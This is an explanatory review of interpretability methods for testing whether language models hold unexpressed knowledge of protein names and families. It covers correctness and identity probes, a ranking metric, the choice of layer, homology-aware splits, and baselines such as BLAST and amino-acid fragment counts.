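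In an invented example, a model reads the sequence of the protein ASPRV1, and the candidate names are "ASPRV1" and the names of four other aspartic proteases.

| Candidate name | Correctness probe | Output probability |
|---|---|---|
| ASPRV1 (correct) | 0.46 | 0.2% |
| DDI2 | 0.52 | 3% |
| Pepsin A | 0.21 | 4% |
| Renin | 0.17 | 1% |
| Cathepsin D | 0.12 | 0.1% |

The probe ranks the correct name above three of the four wrong ones, so K is 0.75. The output probability ranks it above only cathepsin D, so K is 0.25. The activations contain more information about the name than the output probabilities do, but the probe's first choice is still wrong. A single protein is weak evidence, because five names in random order give a K of 0.75 or higher 40% of the time. To claim hidden knowledge, one would need to show that the probe has a higher average K over many proteins than the output probability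 and the other external scorers.

### Answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on about 1,700 questions. The questions covered people's spouses, book authors, product makers and musicians' record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model mark them. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand.

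The probe beat the best external scorer for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, but 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama. P(True) was always the best external scorer, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other wording of the answer had appeared and that the answer's output probability was below 1%. Repeated sampling can therefore miss answers that a model can recognise.

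One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers compared two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The output probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected it. The probe still gets the maximum K because K depends only on the order of the scores.

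The size of the gap depends on the scorers. The definition requires the internal scorer to beat every possible external one, but only three were tested. The probe was also trained on labelled examples and the external scorers were not, which favours the probe. However, a better probe might find more knowledge. The probe was still usually wrong when the researchers used it to pick one answer from the full list, which always included the true answer. It was right 32% of the time, compared with 21% for the models' ordinary answers.

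### A weaker test on token probabilities

An earlier test looked for unspoken knowledge in the outputs alone. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, describe a model that named Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gave a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. They measured how often this happens with

    Hits@k = (questions where one of the k most probable tokens matches the answer) / (all questions)

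Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% with k = 1 and 57.9% with k = 5 on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general facts.

Much of that rise may not reflect knowledge. With k = 5, the model effectively gets five guesses, and a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. Most enzyme names end in "-ase", so the token "ase" would match almost any enzyme. Unlike K, Hits@k also does not account for how many wrong answers rank above the right one. Because Hits@k uses only token probabilities, a high score counts as external knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense.

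The same study has a more useful result for models that abstain. Tao and colleagues let the models answer "unsure", then repeated the test with the tokens for that reply blocked. On the most popular DBpedia subjects, blocking them raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0%, but Qwen2 72B's only from 17.3% to 20.1%. One could run the same comparison on proteins such as AcrIIA17, on which three of the newer models abstained.

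### Correctness probes and known training data

A model may be unable to name a protein because the protein was not in its training data. Researchers can rarely check this, but the training data for the OLMo 2 models is public. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched that data for the subjects of factual questions, then gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions. They report that the 7-billion-parameter model internally encoded 84% of the facts whose subjects appeared only once in the data, but expressed only 54%.

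Those two figures are not comparable. The 54% is the share of answers that were correct, while the 84% is the average score a correctness probe gave to correct answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would produce the same 84%.

Ye and colleagues trained a second classifier, SAPLMA, to score all four options from the activations, and counted how often the correct option scored highest. This is much closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it still favours the classifier somewhat, because the classifier always picked its top option while most of the model's answers were sampled from its probabilities. The table shows the share of correct choices for rare facts and for news events after March 2025, which the models could not have seen in training.

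| OLMo 2 model | Rare facts, model | Rare facts, classifier | Later events, model | Later events, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 54% | 76% | 33% | 53% |
| 13B | 61% | 77% | 36% | 49% |
| 32B | 68% | 79% | 44% | 60% |

On rare facts, the classifier's lead shrinks from 22 to 11 points as the models grow, which fits Ye and colleagues' view that larger models express more of what they have learned. But the classifier also leads by 12 to 20 points on events that happened after training. The models could not have known about those events, so the classifier probably used background knowledge or clues in the wording of the options. Some of its lead on rare facts may therefore not reflect hidden knowledge either. On a second set of recent news questions, however, it had no clear advantage.

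### How much is really hidden?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave small models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its activations scored the valid conclusion above the invalid one in 96% of pairs, and the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so in 89%. The output scores evidently favoured "yes" so strongly that the evidence never changed the model's answer. Subtracting one constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores in ranking pairs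 was only about one percentage point.

This is a serious problem for studies that compare a probe only with a model's written answers. It applies less to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which a constant bias towards "correct" doesn't change. The probe also beat P(True), which is essentially the same measurement as Villuri and colleagues' output difference. The two studies may disagree because the logic task put everything the model needed in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall facts from training. To name a protein, a model must both use the sequence in the prompt and recall which name goes with it.

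Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, asked whether such probes detect anything specific to the model. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well overall as probes on the model's own, apparently because models tend to fail on the same questions. A model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models differed, but none on mathematics. A probe that predicts whether a model will name a protein correctly could likewise be detecting that the protein is hard to name. Ranking several names for the same protein avoids this problem, because the protein's difficulty is the same for every name.

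According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's internal state when it recalls the wrong fact is indistinguishable from its state when it answers correctly. If this holds for proteins, a probe could miss the error when a model strongly associates ASPRV1's sequence with DDI2.

The models in the probe studies were small, but larger models also fail to recall facts they have learned. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98% of the facts tested but could not directly recall 26 to 34%. Reasoning reduced the share they could not recall to 11 to 12%. Recall also depended on a fact's popularity and the direction of the question. Direction may matter for proteins because sequence files usually print the name before the letters, so a model trained on them gets more practice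 at predicting letters from a name than the reverse.

### Ranking the names of proteins

ASPRV1 is also called SASPase and retroviral-like aspartic protease 1. All three names are correct, but a model can give them very different probabilities. An eight-token name with a probability of 50% for each token has a total probability of 0.4%, while a two-token name with 20% for each token has 4%. Taking the nth root of an n-token name's probability corrects for length, but it can give a long name a high score because it is predictable English. Once a model has written "green fluor", the rest of "green fluorescent protein" is nearly certain whatever the protein sequence was.

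The name "aspartic protease" fits all five candidates in the invented example, but it is correct only at the family level. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions such as where something is located, for which a city, a state and a country can all be right. A protein test can't avoid it, so it needs a separate question and candidate list for each level of identity. Gekhman and colleagues also left out questions with easily guessed answers, such as a person's occupation. Questions about the source organism have the same weakness, because "human" or "*E. coli*" will often be a good guess.

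Models also favour famous names. Pepsin appears in far more text than ASPRV1, so its name starts with a higher probability whatever the sequence. Comparing the real protein with a shuffled control helps to remove this advantage:

    adjusted score(a) = log P(a | real sequence) − log P(a | shuffled sequence)

Suppose "pepsin A" has a probability of 4% after the real sequence and 5% after the shuffled one, while "ASPRV1" has 0.2% and 0.01%. The real sequence makes ASPRV1 twenty times more likely and pepsin A slightly less likely, so ASPRV1 ranks higher on this score. The score uses only output probabilities, so it counts as an external scorer, and a probe would have to outperform it before we could call the knowledge hidden. Averaging over several shuffled copies would be best. When Villuri and colleagues estimated their model's bias from meaningless placeholder text, the result varied with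 the placeholder, and the correction raised accuracy only to 56%.

The probe may learn to prefer certain names. In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues' probe ranked 96% of pairs correctly with the right premises, 82% with no premises, and 83% with premises from another problem, so much of its success came from the conclusions alone. A protein study could run the same check by giving the model the candidate names without a sequence, and then with another protein's sequence. Only the improvement over those scores would be evidence of what the model knows about the protein.

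Training the probe is also difficult, because Gekhman and colleagues' method needs hundreds of questions that the model answers correctly. The latest Claude models might name enough proteins, but outsiders have no access to their activations. Open models' activations are available, but a model that names few proteins correctly provides few training examples, and those are likely to be about famous proteins.

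Finally, a list of candidates supplies the name that the model could not find. Once "ASPRV1" is in the prompt, the model can recall what it has read about that protein, such as the short motif at its active site, and compare this with the sequence. A high score shows that the model can recognise the match when given the name, but it does not show that the identity was already present in the activations when the model read the sequence alone. To test for that, a probe must use activations that the model computed before any name appeared.

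## How is protein identity read from a model's activations with a linear probe?

An identity probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as a protein's family, from the activations a model computes while processing the protein's sequence. Unlike a correctness probe, it doesn't require a candidate name in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published an identity probe for a general-purpose model that processes amino-acid letters, but there is more work on protein language models. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of 13 such models on 15 tasks. A study of a general-purpose model could use most of the same steps.

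### Labels, sequences and prompt

A classifier needs several examples of each label, so the researcher must first choose which level of identity to predict. Families are the easiest level, because large Pfam families have thousands of members. In a hypothetical study, a researcher picks 20 families and draws 200 proteins from each. For each family, the researcher uses 100 proteins to train the classifier and 50 to choose its settings, and holds back 50 for the final test. The final test has 1,000 proteins, and a random guess is right 5% of the time. The training set must exclude close relatives of the test proteins, or the classifier could succeed by matching similar sequences.

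The prompt should contain the protein string and almost nothing else. Even a neutral question changes the activations over the string if it comes first, so any question should come after the string, where it cannot affect them. The researcher can record the activations over the string, then add "Which protein family is this?" and record the reply. The probe and the reply then depend on the same activations.

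### One vector per protein

The model produces far more numbers than a simple classifier can use. Qwen3-8B, an openly available general-purpose model that Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, adapted to proteins, has 36 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. A protein of 300 residues, at two residues per token, gives 150 positions and about 22 million numbers. Proteins also differ in length, while the classifier needs an input of fixed size. The usual solution is to treat each layer separately and average its activations over the T positions of the string:

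    h = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

Joeres and colleagues averaged in this way, but in most of their models the activations at every position can reflect the whole protein. In a general-purpose model, early positions reflect little of the string, so an average mixes them with later positions that reflect more of it. An average also retains much information about the protein's composition. Before the first layer, it depends almost entirely on which tokens occur rather than on their order.

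The alternative is to use only the last token's activation, which can draw on the whole string. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and length could be a clue to a protein's family too. The last token of a protein string may also carry mostly information about the next residue. One could instead average over the second half of the string, or add a line break after it and read the activation there, and choose between these options by how well the probe does on the validation proteins.

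Multi-letter tokens make it harder to say which residue an activation describes. A tokeniser might split MSKGEELFTG, the start of GFP, into MS, KG, EEL, FT and G. The activation at EEL covers three residues, so a probe cannot make a separate prediction for the middle one. The token boundaries can also move in a related protein that differs by one letter, so two residues that shared a token in GFP may fall into separate tokens. ProtGPT2, one of the models Joeres and colleagues studied, uses multi-letter tokens, and they left it out of every test on single residues.

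A probe may still identify the whole protein when tokens span several residues and blur their positions. When Joeres and colleagues probed for superfamily, a broader group than a family, ProtGPT2, which uses such tokens, scored 0.775, and ProGen2 Medium, a model of similar size that uses one token per residue, scored 0.769. This result may not carry over to general-purpose models, because ProtGPT2's tokens came from protein sequences and theirs come mostly from ordinary text. Putting spaces between the letters usually forces one token per residue, but a model may have seen few proteins written that way, so a careful study would test sequences both with and without spaces.

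Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite worry in *Lost in Tokenization*, that single-letter tokens break up the short patterns that carry a protein's function. Twelve of the 13 models that Joeres and colleagues probed use single-letter tokens, and their activations still separate superfamilies well. So single-letter tokens can't be a serious obstacle for a model with enough training on proteins.

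### Fitting the classifier

For each family k, the classifier learns a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k. From a protein's pooled activation h it computes a score for every family and turns the scores into probabilities:

    P(y = k | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_k = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

W is the table of weights, with one row per family. If three families score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier predicts the first. This method is called multinomial logistic regression. It has the same form as the model's last step, with families in place of tokens.

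Training adjusts W and b to make the following quantity as small as possible over the N training proteins, where y_i is the true family of protein i:

    −(1/N) Σ_i log P(y = y_i | h_i) + λ Σ W²

The first term grows when the classifier gives the true family a low probability. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher uses the validation proteins to set its strength λ. Without regularisation, the classifier in the invented study could fit its 2,000 training proteins perfectly even with randomly assigned families, because it has 4,096 numbers for each protein. High accuracy on the training proteins is therefore not evidence that the activations encode protein family, so the researcher tests the classifier on proteins used neither to train it nor to set λ.

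*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) rescales activations to a common spread, then applies the same kind of penalty. It uses linear probes because such a simple classifier is more likely to read what an activation encodes than to learn the task itself. However, a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026) studies models that read DNA. It compares probes on an unchanged model with the same model after further training on the task, and treats the difference as a sign of how much information the probes miss. A failed linear probe is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

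### Choosing the layer

The researcher fits a separate classifier for each layer, picks the layer that does best on the validation proteins, and scores it once on the test proteins. Ye and colleagues chose the layer for their correctness probes this way. Choosing the layer on the test proteins would inflate the result. If all 36 layers were equally accurate and made independent errors, the best layer's score on 1,000 proteins would exceed its true accuracy by about three percentage points by chance. The actual inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors.

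For proteins, linear probes usually work best on a layer before the last, though many studies use the last layer. Joeres and colleagues tested 186 combinations of model and task, and the last layer was best in only 39. On tasks about whole proteins, accuracy typically rose quickly over the first few layers, peaked at an intermediate layer and fell in the deepest layers. On tasks about single residues, it tended to keep rising almost to the last layer.

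Joeres and colleagues attribute this to the model's training to predict residues, which makes its last layers specialise in residues and represent the protein as a whole less well. To test the explanation, they trained a medium-sized ESM-2 model further on six whole-protein tasks. Accuracy on those tasks then generally rose from layer to layer, and the model became worse at predicting residues.

Much of the information about protein identity can be lost in the last layer. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours among ESM-2's activations that belonged to the same superfamily, leaving out members of the same family. The share of these distant relatives fell from about 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.4 in the last. A review, *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language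 Models* (2025), cites a similar finding for features specific to one family, which were clearest in the early and middle layers.

The last layer also seems to be a weak place to probe in general-purpose models, at least on text. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 series, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Probes at the best layer, and the best point inside that layer, were substantially more accurate than probes on the last layer's output. The best layer for proteins in such a model can't be known in advance, so a probe study has to try them all. A first pass can use a fraction of the data. With ESM-2 models, Joeres and colleagues needed only 15% of the data to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best performance.

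### What the activations of protein models contain

The table shows how well linear probes did for five of the 13 models, each at its best layer. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing.

| Model | Superfamily | Source species | Place in the cell | Whether a GFP variant glows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.442 | 0.546 |
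| ESM-2, 3 billion | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.621 | 0.888 |
| ProtT5 | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.577 | 0.821 |
| ProGen2 Medium | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.529 | 0.739 |
| ProtGPT2 | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.531 | 0.727 |

Joeres and colleagues chose the best layer using the same data on which they report its score, so the scores are probably a little too high, but a linear classifier can clearly recover several levels of identity from a protein model's activations. The superfamily result is the most relevant to family identity. It comes from a collection that groups sequences at 40% similarity to leave out near-copies, so the probes could not rely on them.

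The species result is easier to misread because it covers only 13 species, which include heat-loving bacteria and prefer widely different temperatures. Proteins that must survive heat differ in composition from others, so a probe might separate some of these species by that difference alone. The layers that were good for predicting a protein's melting temperature were largely the same as those for predicting its species, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

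The GFP column covers about 54,000 laboratory variants of one protein, which share 97% of their letters on average. The largest ESM-2 model scored 0.888, so averaging over positions evidently does not remove the effect of a few changed letters. But the probe learned from tens of thousands of labelled variants, and Joeres and colleagues had removed the variants of intermediate brightness.

These results apply only partly to general-purpose models like Claude or Gemini. Nine of the 13 models use the residues on both sides of each position, whereas general-purpose models process text from left to right. The other four, which also work from left to right, scored 0.719 to 0.775 on superfamilies, compared with 0.821 to 0.837 for the seven two-sided models with at least 150 million parameters. The models also differ in their training data, so direction may not explain the whole gap. All 13 were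 trained only on proteins, have at most 3 billion parameters, and cannot produce a verbal report to compare with the probe's output.

Protein and text models may also differ in how their layers are organised. Valeriani and colleagues found a more complicated pattern across the layers of Llama 2 70B, which they examined on text, than across those of ESM-2. In *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, Hart, Han and colleagues (2026) compared four text models with protein models of the same design. They measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between positions, relied on a token's position rather than on what the token was. In three of the four pairs, this balance varied more in the protein model. Models of the same design can therefore use attention differently depending on whether they learned from proteins or text, and a model that learned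 from both might resemble either.

### The nearest evidence from models that can answer

Zhuang and colleagues addressed the question more directly by testing NatureLM and Intern-S1, two models that read amino-acid letters and reply in text. Both had special training on scientific data, so neither is an ordinary general-purpose model. The researchers sorted proteins into groups of homologues that shared at least half of their letters. They then clustered the models' last-layer activations for their outputs and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the groups. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Intern-S1 scored 0.690 and NatureLM 0.492.

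Zhuang and colleagues regard these scores as low and call the activations highly disorganised. But both scores are far above 0, which matters more for the question of latent identity. NatureLM could hardly answer questions about proteins. Given only the sequence, it averaged 6.8 points in their question test, where the best result of any model with any input was 87. A model's activations can apparently still group related proteins together when its answers about proteins are useless.

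This is suggestive but falls short of an identity probe. The activations come from the model's output, so they may reflect what it was writing rather than what it represented while reading. Proteins that share half their letters might also produce similar activations in a model that had learned nothing about protein families. A test of Intern-S1 and NatureLM would need activations from the protein string itself and more distantly related proteins.

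In RumiFold, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the activations of the protein language model ESM-C instead of the protein's letters, and trained about 700 million added parameters to predict protein structures. For each of 660 test proteins, they then counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the activations had the same broad function. The share was 37% in ESM-C's activations, against 4% by chance. In Qwen3-8B's activations, it was 54% after the training on structure, even though that training used no labels for function, and 69% after further training on function.

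The result does not show what Qwen3-8B had learned from text, because ESM-C had already done much of the recognition. Lu and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-8B the letters only to test its answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.110 at listing a protein's functions, compared with 0.683 for RumiFold. An obvious next experiment would be to train a probe on the original model's activations over the same letters, since its weights are public and its answers leave so much room for improvement.

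### One protein, one sequence

All of these tests probe for groups of proteins. Probing for an exact protein is harder because it has only one sequence. If the label is human ASPRV1, that sequence is the only example, so nothing is left for testing once the classifier has trained on it. Testing on the same sequence would be pointless because the same prompt gives the same activations each time. The classifier would only have to memorize them, and a list of the sequences would work as well.

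The shortage of examples also affects how to interpret a probe's success. After tests that included artificially designed proteins, Joeres and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy depends on whether its own training data, not the language model's, contain enough similar sequences. A probe for exact proteins has no similar sequences to train on unless the researcher finds some. Researchers can get around this in three ways, each of which changes the question being tested.

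| Remedy | What the classifier learns from | What success measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Other stretches of the same protein | Whether the activations link separate parts of one protein |
| Orthologues | The same protein in other species | Whether the activations group the versions of one protein |
| Map to names | Other proteins and their names | Whether the activations vary with what the names mean |

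Using fragments comes closest to testing whether a probe can identify the exact protein. A researcher could cut GFP into six pieces, train the probe on three and test it on the other three. The pieces must not overlap, or the probe could match them by their shared letters. Each piece also needs its own prompt, because a model that reads the whole sequence has already seen the earlier pieces when it reaches the later ones. The letters of one piece don't reveal those of another, so a correct match suggests that the model learned from its training data which pieces belong together. But pieces of one protein can also have similar compositions, and recognising the family or the organism may be enough to match them. The other labels should therefore include related proteins from the same organism.

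If the label is the family instead, all fragments of one protein belong on the same side of the train-test split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* likewise keeps activations from one chain of reasoning, which are strongly correlated, on the same side.

Orthologues are the counterparts of a protein in other species, descended from a single gene in the species' common ancestor. A classifier could be trained on the mouse and cow versions of ASPRV1 and tested on the human one. It would then no longer be identifying the database entry, since it has to ignore the differences between species. Orthologues can also be too similar to make a useful test. The human and cow versions of TMEM68, an enzyme that Lu and colleagues studied, share 93% of their residues, so simply comparing the sequences would match them. The test becomes informative if the orthologues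 are distant and the wrong options include close relatives of the correct protein, such as DDI2, which one model confused with ASPRV1.

The third remedy replaces the separate labels with a space of names. A text-embedding model turns each protein name into a vector e, in such a way that names with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researcher then looks for a matrix M that predicts the name's vector from the protein's activation:

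    minimise Σ_i ‖M h_i − e_i‖² + λ‖M‖²

For a new protein, the researcher computes Mh and picks the candidate name whose vector points in the most similar direction. The protein needs no training example of its own, because M is learned from other proteins. However, the vectors for "aspartic protease ASPRV1" and "aspartic protease DDI2" are probably close together, so this method may identify the right family but the wrong protein. It can't be expected to identify a protein whose name is only a serial number, like DUF3119.

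Lu and colleagues tried a simpler, related method. For each test protein, they found the nearest training protein in the activations of a protein language model and copied its written description. On a measure of shared phrases, the copied descriptions scored 33.5 out of 100 with ESM-C's last layer and 45.9 with an earlier one. Activations can therefore be used to find the right wording without any training on that wording. However, about half of the test proteins had descriptions that appeared word for word in the training set, so many of these successes required only finding a related protein with the same description.

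### Counting only the proteins the model failed to name

A probe's accuracy on only the sequences that the model failed to name shows whether the probe finds anything the model leaves unsaid. High overall accuracy does not show this. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which concerns requests written in ordinary language, reports the accuracy of probes on several models beside the accuracy of the models' own classifications. Comparing two such totals may not settle this, because a probe and a model that are each right about 300 proteins out of 1,000 may be right about the same 300 or about entirely different ones.

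In the invented study, the model names the family of 300 of the 1,000 test proteins. The probe's results divide as follows.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named the family | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Model did not | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The probe is right for 630 of 1,000 proteins (63%), but the model could already name 280 of those 630. On the 700 proteins that the model could not name, the probe is right 350 times (50%), while guessing among 20 families would be right about 35 times (5%). This would be strong evidence that a classifier can use the activations to recover families that the model did not report, but not yet that the model itself had recognised them.

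The probe missed 20 proteins that the model named, so it evidently failed to find information that the model had. The same may be true of some of the 350 failures in the row below.

The 5% chance rate also needs checking, because the unnamed proteins may not be spread evenly across the 20 families. If the model named every protein in six families and none in the other 14, the 700 unnamed proteins would all come from those 14, and guessing among them would be correct 7% of the time. The 350 successes could also be every protein in seven families and none in the rest, which would be a much narrower finding than "half of the unnamed proteins". Accuracy should therefore be reported for each family as well as in total.

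A larger unfairness is that the probe chooses among 20 families, while the model has to produce a name from all of Pfam. Showing the model the same 20 options fixes this. Suppose the model then gets another 200 of the 700 right, and the probe had been right about 190 of these. That leaves the probe right about 160 of the remaining 500, or 32%. This is still well above chance, but more than half of the apparent gap came from how the question was asked.

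When the model abstained, the researcher needs only the probe's accuracy. When the model gave a wrong family, the researcher should also count how often the probe picks the true family and how often it picks the one the model named.

The number of proteins a model fails to name limits how precisely a study can measure the probe's accuracy on them. To measure an accuracy near 50% to within five points with 95% confidence, a study needs about 384 such proteins. At the failure rates in Mungall and Joachimiak's family test, it would need to start with about 700 proteins for Gemini 4 Neon and 2,900 for Claude Fable 5.2. It would need more if related proteins tend to succeed or fail together.

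## How can the model's knowledge be told apart from what the probe learned?

When a probe recovers half of the families a model failed to name, the model may have represented those families internally. Alternatively, the model's activations may only have carried the sequence, and the probe may have learned the families from the letters that related proteins share. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to compare the probe with classifiers that cannot draw on the model's training.

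### The sequence is still in the activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model reads from left to right and its starting weights are random, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activation at their last token is zero. This holds before training and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models, and they reconstructed prompts exactly from one layer's activations at every position. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order, trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed activation.

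The activation at the end of a protein string therefore identifies the whole string, even in a model with no training at all. (The proof does not cover an average over positions.) Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already worked out what this means for probes. Let S be the sequence, H the activations and Y the label, such as the family. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures how much H reduces our uncertainty about Y. Since the model computes H from S, it cannot add information about Y:

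    I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; S)

If the letters S can be recovered from the activations H, the two sides are equal, and the activations hold exactly as much information about the family as the letters do. This is true whether or not the model has learned anything about proteins.

Models can differ in how easily a classifier can extract the family from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the input itself, which has a single correct reconstruction that is hard to compute efficiently. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but do not offer one. A practical measure is the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. If a probe reaches 50% accuracy with 20 proteins per family, and a similar classifier needs 200 when it works from the letters, the model has made the family easier to extract.

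### Any labels can be fitted

Without regularisation, the probe in the invented study could fit its 2,000 training proteins perfectly even with random labels, because it has 4,096 numbers for each. To see why, suppose that the 2,000 activation vectors are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For each family k, the researcher looks for weights w_k such that

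    w_k · h_i = 1 if protein i has label k, and 0 otherwise

This gives 2,000 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. Because the vectors are independent, the equations have a solution for any set of labels, true or false.

For two labels, Cover's theorem gives the exact number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, for m vectors in general position in n dimensions, and a classifier without a constant term, the number is

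    2 Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} C(m − 1, k)

where C(m − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m − 1. If m is at most n, this equals 2^m, which is every possible labelling. At m = 2n it is exactly half of them. With 4,096 numbers per protein, a researcher would need 8,192 proteins before even half of the possible labellings became impossible to fit.

Linear classifiers can often fit real activations as well as they fit randomly scattered points. In *RAPTOR* (2026), which tested six text datasets on 28 layers of a model, a linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations. But a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of how a probe will do on new data. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which used slightly more complex probes, 591 probes fitted their training data well, but only 165 of them also did well on new data, and the other 426 failed almost completely.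 Only results on held-out proteins can therefore count as evidence of what the model knows.

A probe trained on too few examples can also miss information that the activations contain. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe's score on one control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. A study with a negative result should therefore check that its probe can detect something the activations are known to contain, such as whether a protein has many water-repelling residues.

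### Relatives on both sides of the split

Held-out results can also mislead if a test protein has a near-copy in the training set, because the probe then only has to match the two. A researcher might conclude that the activations represent the protein family, when the probe would fail on any member that differed slightly from the training proteins.

A homology-aware split prevents this. The researcher compares all the sequences, groups those that share more than a chosen proportion of their residues, and puts each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Strict thresholds exclude many proteins. In *ProtTrans*, which introduced ProtT5, Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues (2020) built a test set for predicting helices and strands. They removed proteins that shared more than 20% of their residues with a training protein or with each other, which reduced about 18,000 candidates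 to 364.

When a probe is tested on protein family, no split can remove all resemblance between the training and test proteins, because members of a family are related by definition. If the researcher withholds an entire family from training, the probe has no label for it. A nearest-relative search measures how many test proteins can be identified from the remaining resemblance alone. A program such as BLAST aligns each test protein with the training proteins, allowing for gaps, and scores identical and chemically similar residues. The researcher then gives each test protein the label of its best match. If this method correctly labels 500 of the 700 proteins that the model did not name, most of those proteins were easy to identify. A probe that correctly labels 350 is then less accurate than a standard tool, although it may still identify some of the 200 that the tool misses.

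A model could lose to BLAST and still have learned something about proteins. BLAST has built-in scores for how readily evolution exchanges one residue for another, and the model could have picked up some of the same regularities from text but use them less well. The BLAST search measures how hard the proteins are to identify, and other controls are needed to find out where the probe's success comes from.

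*Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* (Lindsey) describes a probe that used ESM-2's activations to sort proteins from bacterial viruses into broad functional roles. On proteins with no detectable relative, the probe was right 60% of the time, compared with about 16% for methods that look up similar sequences. This suggests that function is easier to find from ESM-2's activations than by searching for similar sequences. The result needs independent confirmation, since an automated research platform ran the experiments and drafted the report under the authors' direction.

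The same project also shows how much a search depends on its database. The team examined about 600 proteins that had no known function according to a reference collection limited to these viruses. Some had activations far from those of every protein of known function, which made them look like new families. But when the team searched general databases, 94% of the 600 had a near-identical match, usually an uncharacterised entry. A protein's distance from those of known function had almost no correlation with whether it lacked a relative. Researchers who report "no detectable relative" should therefore always name the database they searched.

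### Counting letters and fragments

Even without close relatives in the training set, a probe may rely on clues that are available without the language model. The simplest baseline is a classifier that receives only the protein's length and the proportions of its 20 amino acids. For a stronger baseline, the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on the same proteins, using each protein's counts of the 8,000 possible three-amino-acid fragments.

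A short fragment of a protein's sequence can be a strong clue to its family. Most aspartic proteases have DTG or DSG at the site where they cut other proteins. If all letters were equally common, a particular three-letter fragment would appear by chance in only about 4% of proteins with 300 residues. A classifier that has learned to look for DTG will therefore often find aspartic proteases without any information about what they do. If a probe does no better than this classifier, its success is not evidence that the model recognised the family.

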